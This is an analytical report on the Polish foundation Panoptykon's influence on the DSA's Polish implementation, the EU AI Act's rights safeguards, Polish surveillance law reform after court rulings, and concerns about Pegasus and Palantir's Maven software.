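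Article 38 still has legal force. Agence Europe's *DSA, EU General Court confirms Amazon's obligation to offer recommender systems* reported that in September 2023 the court refused to free Amazon from the duty while it challenged its designation as a very large platform. In a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an appeals court ruled in March 2026 that Meta must let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram see posts in date order, according to PYMNTS's *Dutch Appeals Court Upholds Ruling Requiring Chronological Feeds on Facebook and Instagram* (2026). A date-ordered feed may be dull, as Szymielewicz argues, but Bits of Freedom won a concrete product change, and Panoptykon's work on recommender systems has not yet produced one.

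### Poland's unfinished DSA law

The DSA applies directly in Poland, but the country needed its own law to appoint a regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, and give it powers. The deadline was 17 February 2024. The digital ministry consulted on a bill that January, and Panoptykon published opinions on it in April and August. Panoptykon says in *President's veto further delays the implementation of the DSA in Poland* (2026) that it led the civil society side in two years of negotiations with the government.

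Parliament adopted the bill in December 2025. Days before President Karol Nawrocki had to decide on it, Panoptykon published an appeal by 132 experts to his wife, Marta Nawrocka, who had campaigned on online threats. The president vetoed the bill anyway on 9 January 2026, saying it could enable censorship. Szymielewicz told Warsaw Business Journal that his decision was political rather than substantive. Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026) reported that by then the Commission had already referred Poland to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to implement the DSA effectively.

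The government then split the work between two bills to speed it up. Standerski (2026), a state secretary at the digital ministry, explained that the vetoed bill would have let officials order a platform to restore content if the content was legal and removing it was an obvious mistake or restricted free speech excessively. The new drafts again included orders to restore content, as well as orders against illegal content.

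Nawrocki signed the first bill in September. It made the head of Poland's telecoms regulator the Digital Services Coordinator and allowed the state to penalise platforms, as Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA* reported. On 13 November he vetoed the second. It would have created faster procedures for blocking content linked to crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *President vetoes law blocking illegal content on the internet* (2026). Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent podpisał sześć ustaw, jedną zawetował* (2026) quotes him as saying that he would not give in to blackmail and that the state could already protect the public.

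As of December 2026, Poland has a coordinator but only part of its implementing law. The second bill, which failed, probably contained the procedure for restoring content, since the first dealt with the regulator and its powers. Panoptykon had years of access to the people writing these rules, but a president who disagreed with them could still block the part most relevant to users like SIN.

### The AI Act

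The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, brought campaigners three new safeguards and one clear defeat. The Commission's draft of April 2021 put most duties on the companies that develop AI systems and gave little to the people those systems assess. In November 2021, more than a hundred organisations published a joint statement, *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, which Panoptykon helped draft along with EDRi, Access Now and several others.

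| Subject | Commission's draft | Civil society demand | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the impact on fundamental rights | No duty on organisations using AI | An assessment before any high-risk use | A duty on public bodies, private providers of public services, and some users in credit and insurance (Article 27) |
| Complaints | No right for affected people | A right to complain and obtain a remedy | A right to complain to a supervisory authority (Article 85) |
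| Explanations | No individual right | A right to an explanation of decisions made with AI | A right covering significant decisions that use most listed high-risk systems (Article 86) |
| National security | Exclusion for military uses only | No blanket exclusion | Exclusion for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (Article 2(3)) |

The first three safeguards are narrower than the organisations wanted. Many private employers can use a high-risk hiring system without assessing its effect on fundamental rights. Someone who complains under Article 85 can alert the authority but has no guarantee of a ruling on their own case. The right to an explanation applies only if an AI system played a part in the decision, whereas the Polish loan law covers assessments people make without a computer.

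Panoptykon's share in these gains is impossible to isolate. The demands came from a joint statement, and the Parliament included all three safeguards in its 2023 negotiating position after many of the signatories lobbied for them. Panoptykon can reasonably be credited with helping to write the coalition's programme, but no article of the final Act can be traced to it alone.

In her 2023 interview with European AI & Society Fund, Szymielewicz called for legal limits on AI-powered remote surveillance, such as facial recognition, for both policing and national security. Without them, she warned, governments would write their own rules or campaigners would have to fight for limits in European courts. The final Act restricts the police's use of live facial recognition in public places but excludes systems used exclusively for national security. Member states had wanted that exclusion, and Panoptykon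 did not get the national security limits it sought.

It is too early to know whether the safeguards work. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Fundamental rights assessments are among the delayed duties. The right to an explanation covers the same listed uses, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

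Poland also needs a national law on supervising compliance with the AI Act. The digital ministry published its first draft in October 2024. Szymielewicz was advising the ministry around that time, but this does not show that she shaped the text.

### Larger organisations

Panoptykon, with a staff of ten in Warsaw, works alongside larger and better-funded organisations that use different methods. EDRi's Brussels office coordinates dozens of member groups and uses their expertise to develop common positions. Access Now campaigns worldwide and has policy staff in Brussels. BEUC, the Brussels-based federation of European consumer organisations, can organise complaints in many countries at once. Its 2021 complaint against TikTok led the company to promise in 2022 that it would make changes to its advertising.

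The Vienna organisation noyb concentrates on enforcing data protection law. Before founding it, Max Schrems brought the complaint against Facebook that led the EU's Court of Justice to annul "Safe Harbour", an arrangement for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Panoptykon has no legal victory on that scale. Its advantage is that it can take a problem from a Polish court or ministry to Brussels, and then work on the Polish law that puts the EU rules into effect.

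No observer appears to have ranked these organisations by their influence on either law. In *The Lobby Network* (2021), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, counted 612 companies and business associations lobbying on EU digital policy, which together spent more than €97 million a year. Lobbying on this scale makes it unlikely that any one NGO determined the outcome, but these figures do not measure how persuasive a well-drafted amendment can be.

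Szymielewicz was also vice-president of EDRi from 2012 to 2020, which gave her contacts well beyond Poland and a say in the network's priorities. Her term ended before the Parliament and member states negotiated the DSA and before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

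## Surveillance law: court victories and slow reform

The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2014, and the European Court of Human Rights in 2024, that Polish surveillance law gave people too little protection. Two Panoptykon staff members were among the applicants in the 2024 case. Despite these rulings, as of late 2026 the police can still get a person's phone records without asking a court first, and a secret service that has tapped someone's phone still has no general duty to tell them. The main gain is an act signed in September 2026, which gives judges more control over wiretaps that have already begun.

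### Phone records and wiretaps

Polish law protects the content of a call much better than the record of it. Under the data retention rules, telecoms companies must keep records for twelve months of who contacted whom, when and from where. The police and secret services can request these records without a court's consent. The Ombudsman (Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, 2021) noted that the police may do so without the knowledge or consent of the person concerned. A court can check the requests afterwards, using reports that each agency files twice a year, but is not required to.

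*Privacy in the digital era* (Podkowik, 2015) put the number of requests in 2013 at about 1.75 million, including those from courts and prosecutors. The number of people affected was probably smaller, since one investigation can generate many requests. At the time, officers could ask for the records when investigating any crime, even a trivial one.

Tapping a phone or reading someone's messages outside formal criminal proceedings is called "operational control". An agency needs a prosecutor's written consent and a regional court order to do this. In an emergency it can start at once, but the court must review the decision within five days. Podkowik counted roughly 4,000 such operations a year.

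Most people under surveillance never learn about it unless the material turns up in a criminal trial. But Polish law does provide for telling people when the police have tapped their phones as part of formal criminal proceedings, as deputy Ombudsman Trociuk (2026) pointed out to the Senate. The state therefore already accepts that telling people afterwards need not ruin an investigation.

### The statistics and the 2014 judgment

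Panoptykon's early campaign against data retention relied partly on asking the agencies how often they consulted phone records. Pressure to publish these figures also came from elsewhere. The telecoms regulator was already compiling national totals for the European Commission, and a 2016 act required the justice minister to report to parliament every year.

According to the regulator's figures for 2013, 69 per cent of requests concerned records less than four months old, which suggests that the agencies rarely needed a full year of data. Parliament had already cut the storage period from two years to one in 2012. Panoptykon was campaigning on the subject at the time, but its influence on the decision is unclear.

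Official figures on wiretapping are still poor. Dominika Czerniak, a lawyer in the Ombudsman's office, concluded that nobody can tell how many people the state watches. *Wykonanie wyroku ETPC Pietrzak i Bychawska-Siniarska p. Polsce* (Czerniak, 2025) reports that only the police publish reasonably detailed data and that about 100 wiretaps a year are missing from the prosecutor general's totals.

The Ombudsman and the prosecutor general, not Panoptykon, won the first big court victory. They challenged the surveillance laws in seven motions in 2011 and 2012, which the Constitutional Tribunal decided together on 30 July 2014 (case K 23/11). The Tribunal struck down rules on state agencies' access to phone records, largely because nobody outside the agencies supervised that access. It also found that the wiretapping rules did too little to protect what people tell their lawyers, doctors or journalists.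 The Internal Security Agency lost a vaguely worded power to use wiretaps against threats to the state's "economic well-being". The duty to store everyone's records remained in force because the case did not cover it.

Podkowik, a law clerk at the Tribunal who had previously worked for the Ombudsman, thought that parliament's inaction and reports of illegal surveillance of politicians and journalists had probably prompted the case. The Tribunal had warned parliament in 2006 that the law did not require people to be told about a wiretap after it ended, and parliament had ignored the warning. Panoptykon may have helped to keep the subject in public view, but there is little basis for crediting it with the judgment.

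### The 2016 laws

The Tribunal gave parliament 18 months to repair the law. The new Law and Justice government met the deadline with an act of 15 January 2016, which Panoptykon opposed. The act introduced the optional twice-yearly check by a court, a minimal response to the demand for outside supervision. In a reform proposal, Panoptykon (2023) said the act had also made it easier for the agencies to get telecoms and internet data. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, found the act's safeguards insufficient in June 2016.

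The Anti-Terrorism Act followed the same month. It lets the head of the Internal Security Agency put foreigners suspected of links to terrorism under surveillance for up to three months without a court order. Panoptykon had exposed the secret draft, but parliament passed the bill.

Panoptykon had more success in 2023, when the same government withdrew a bill that would have extended data retention to email and messaging services. Even so, its influence is hard to isolate, because the legislative package also contained unpopular rules on the order of television channels. The withdrawal prevented a large expansion of surveillance but left in place the existing retention rules, which Panoptykon also considered unlawful. Its argument was strong, because the EU's Court of Justice annulled the directive behind the Polish rules in April 2014 and has since held that EU law generally forbids states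 to store everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime.

### Pegasus and the promise of reform

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can give its operator access to nearly everything on a phone. Polish secret services, led by the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, began using it in 2017. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition politician who ran his party's 2019 election campaign. Wojciech Hermeliński, a former head of the State Electoral Commission, said the 2019 elections had been unfair, though not rigged.

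Panoptykon had a detailed plan for reform before the names of Polish Pegasus victims became public in December 2021. *Osiodłać Pegaza* ("Saddling Pegasus"; Bodnar, Borkowski and colleagues, 2019), a report published by the Ombudsman's office, proposed an independent body to supervise the services and a stronger right for people to learn about surveillance. Panoptykon's lawyer Wojciech Klicki was one of its seven co-authors, along with Adam Bodnar, then Ombudsman, and Jacek Cichocki, a former interior minister.

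In September 2023, a month before the parliamentary election, Panoptykon sent all the parties an updated version of the proposal, prepared with lawyers and other organisations. According to Panoptykon's press release, the agencies would have to inform people twelve months after a wiretap ended or after collecting data about them. The proposal kept the independent supervisory body and did not call for a ban on spyware. Szymielewicz has said that tools like Pegasus can be legal with proper safeguards.

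The parties that won the election promised in point 19 of their coalition agreement that citizens would have a right to know about the services' interest in them. Panoptykon's *Kontrola nad służbami znalazła się w umowie koalicyjnej* (2023) welcomed the promise as something the foundation had long demanded. The timing and similar content make Panoptykon's influence plausible. But these parties had also made the use of Pegasus one of their central criticisms of the outgoing government, and both the Tribunal and the Ombudsman had already raised notification.

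### The Strasbourg judgment

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland on 28 May 2024. The applicants had filed the case in 2017. EDRi's *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens’ privacy rights* lists them as Klicki and Szymielewicz from Panoptykon, Dominika Bychawska-Siniarska and Barbara Grabowska-Moroz from the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, and the barrister Mikołaj Pietrzak.

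None of the applicants could prove that the state had watched them. The European Court of Human Rights normally hears only people who can show that a law has affected them personally, which would make secret surveillance almost impossible to challenge. It therefore makes an exception where a law could apply to the applicant and the country offers no effective way to complain. The applicants argued that this was the case in Poland, according to the Court's *Right to respect for private life of applicants who complained* (2024). The Court agreed and examined the law itself.

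The European Court of Human Rights found three breaches of the right to private life, in the rules on operational control, on data retention and on surveillance under the Anti-Terrorism Act. UODO's *Comments on the draft act strengthening judicial oversight of operational surveillance* (2026) summarises the reasons. Judicial review of wiretaps was "illusory", the law did not properly protect communications between lawyers and clients, and people had no right to learn about the surveillance even once it was safe to tell them. Judges saw only the material selected by the agency requesting the wiretap, so they could not reliably tell whether it was justified.

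Notes from Poland's *Polish surveillance law violates human rights, rules European court* (2024) reported that the Court was also concerned about political influence, because the same person served as justice minister and prosecutor general. That arrangement continued after the change of government, and Waldemar Żurek held both posts in 2025.

This judgment is Panoptykon's strongest result on surveillance. Its staff supplied two of the five applicants, and the Court accepted their main criticisms. The other three applicants and the European Criminal Bar Association, which intervened to support lawyers' confidentiality, share the credit. The Court can only find a violation, and it is up to Poland to change the law.

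### Why reform took so long

In autumn 2024 Szymielewicz told the German news site netzpolitik.org that the new government was not implementing the ruling. Henning's interview, *No change has happened, absolutely none*, takes its title from her remark about border policy, abortion and LGBTQ rights, but she was similarly critical of the government on surveillance. Bodnar, who co-wrote the 2019 report, had become justice minister. "So he knows exactly how this problem should be resolved," she said, and she could not explain why he had not resolved it.

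In August 2025 the Ombudsman wrote to the three responsible ministers to ask for fundamental changes. The justice ministry replied in October that it saw the need for reform but that the work was complicated (Ministerstwo Sprawiedliwości 2025). It said Parliament would have to amend many statutes, most of them the responsibility of the interior ministry, and three departments had to agree on the changes. These difficulties are real, since each agency has its own act, but they are a weaker excuse given that the government had promised reform two years earlier and its justice minister until that summer had helped to write a plan.

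On 30 September 2025, Panoptykon's representatives met the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, and the minister for the secret services, Tomasz Siemoniak, at the justice ministry. Amnesty International, the Helsinki Foundation and two of the applicants also attended. By then the government was preparing a narrower bill, limited mainly to the courts' powers over wiretaps.

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, made up of government representatives, oversees how states carry out the Court's judgments. It can press Poland for changes but cannot make them itself. Poland's foreign ministry, which represents the country in Strasbourg cases, had already conceded that the bill would not be enough, as the Ombudsman reported in April 2026. The ministry said Poland also needed to notify people of surveillance, let them challenge a wiretap afterwards and reform data retention.

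### The 2026 act

The government sent its bill to the Sejm on 1 April 2026. UODO complained that the government had not consulted it while preparing the draft, although the law required this. The Sejm took its final vote on 4 September, and the president signed the act on 25 September, according to Do Rzeczy's *Kolejne ustawy na biurku prezydenta. Nawrocki zdecydował* (2026).

| What the critics wanted | What the government's reform offered |
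|---|---|
| Courts explain why they allow a wiretap | Courts must give reasons |
| Courts supervise a wiretap while it is running | Courts may ask for the material and stop the wiretap |
| Courts can demand more evidence before approving a wiretap | No explicit power |
| The person learns about the wiretap afterwards | No duty to tell them |
| Limits on storing and consulting phone records | No change |
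| An independent supervisory body | No such body |

The agencies must also tell the court the results of each wiretap and inform it when they destroy certain material. *Sądy zyskają większą kontrolę nad podsłuchami służb* (Łozińska, 2026) reports that the prosecutor general will have to disclose every year how many people were under surveillance. These figures could fill part of the statistical gap Czerniak described.

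Trociuk called the bill the first in 15 years to strengthen safeguards against covert surveillance, but doubted that judges would use their new powers much. Most applications go to the Warsaw Regional Court, where judges handle them while on duty and have no continuing responsibility for a case. The version the Sejm passed in July, before the Senate amended it, let judges ask for recordings but did not say whether they should listen to all of them. It also set no deadline for reporting the results; Trociuk suggested 30 days.

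The most important disagreement was over whether the law should explicitly let judges request more material when they first decide whether to allow a wiretap. Siemoniak told a parliamentary committee in July that this was unnecessary and that judges already asked for more when they had doubts, especially since a regulation of December 2024. He also found it hard to imagine a court assessing everything an agency had collected. Trociuk agreed that judges did not need the whole file every time, but replied that public bodies may act only on a legal basis and that no provision gave judges the power to request more. Trociuk has the better argument, because an agency can refuse a request that it has no legal duty to meet.

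Panoptykon's main demand, notification, is still unmet. In November 2026 UODO was contesting a court's position on whether people can find out what the services hold on them, according to Telepolis' *Służby cię inwigilowały?*. In July the European Commission also took Poland to the EU's Court of Justice because people have no independent authority to turn to when, for example, prosecutors break data protection rules, as Rzeczpospolita's *Komisja Europejska pozywa Polskę. Chodzi o dyrektywę policyjną* (2026) reported.

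Meanwhile, the secret services have been seeking new powers. Łozińska (2026), in *Służby chcą szerszego dostępu do danych. Są ryzyka?*, described a plan to let the heads of the civilian and military foreign intelligence services collect information from international telecoms traffic. Panoptykon's work on surveillance law remains largely defensive. In late 2026 it was still publishing recommendations on how the police, secret services and prosecutors should handle data.

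### Palantir and the Polish army

Panoptykon has also questioned the defence ministry's plans to buy software from Palantir, an American data analysis company. The ministry and Palantir signed a letter of intent to introduce Maven, a system that combines battlefield data to shorten the time between finding a target and deciding to strike it. Panoptykon's *Czy Palantir może szpiegować polskie wojsko*, published on 5 November 2026, accepts that the army needs strengthening but objects that nobody appears to have checked the system's security. The Internal Security Agency told the broadcaster TVN24 that it had neither produced nor received any such assessment since December 2023, and that nobody at the defence ministry or the prime minister's office had asked for one.

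Louis Mosley, a senior Palantir executive, guaranteed in an interview sponsored by the company that customers keep control of its system. Panoptykon responded by citing the Pegasus spyware. On 12 October 2026 Magdalena Sroka presented the findings of the parliamentary inquiry into Pegasus, which concluded that the Polish state had never fully controlled the spyware. Data left the country, and NSO Group could have accessed it, although the inquiry did not establish whether it did. The services knew about this weakness but still used Pegasus.

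The comparison is a good reason to check Maven for the same flaw before signing a contract, though it does not show that Maven has it. Panoptykon also warned that the army could become so dependent on Palantir that leaving would be too expensive. The digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, has asked the defence ministry for an audit too, so the foundation has an ally in the government.
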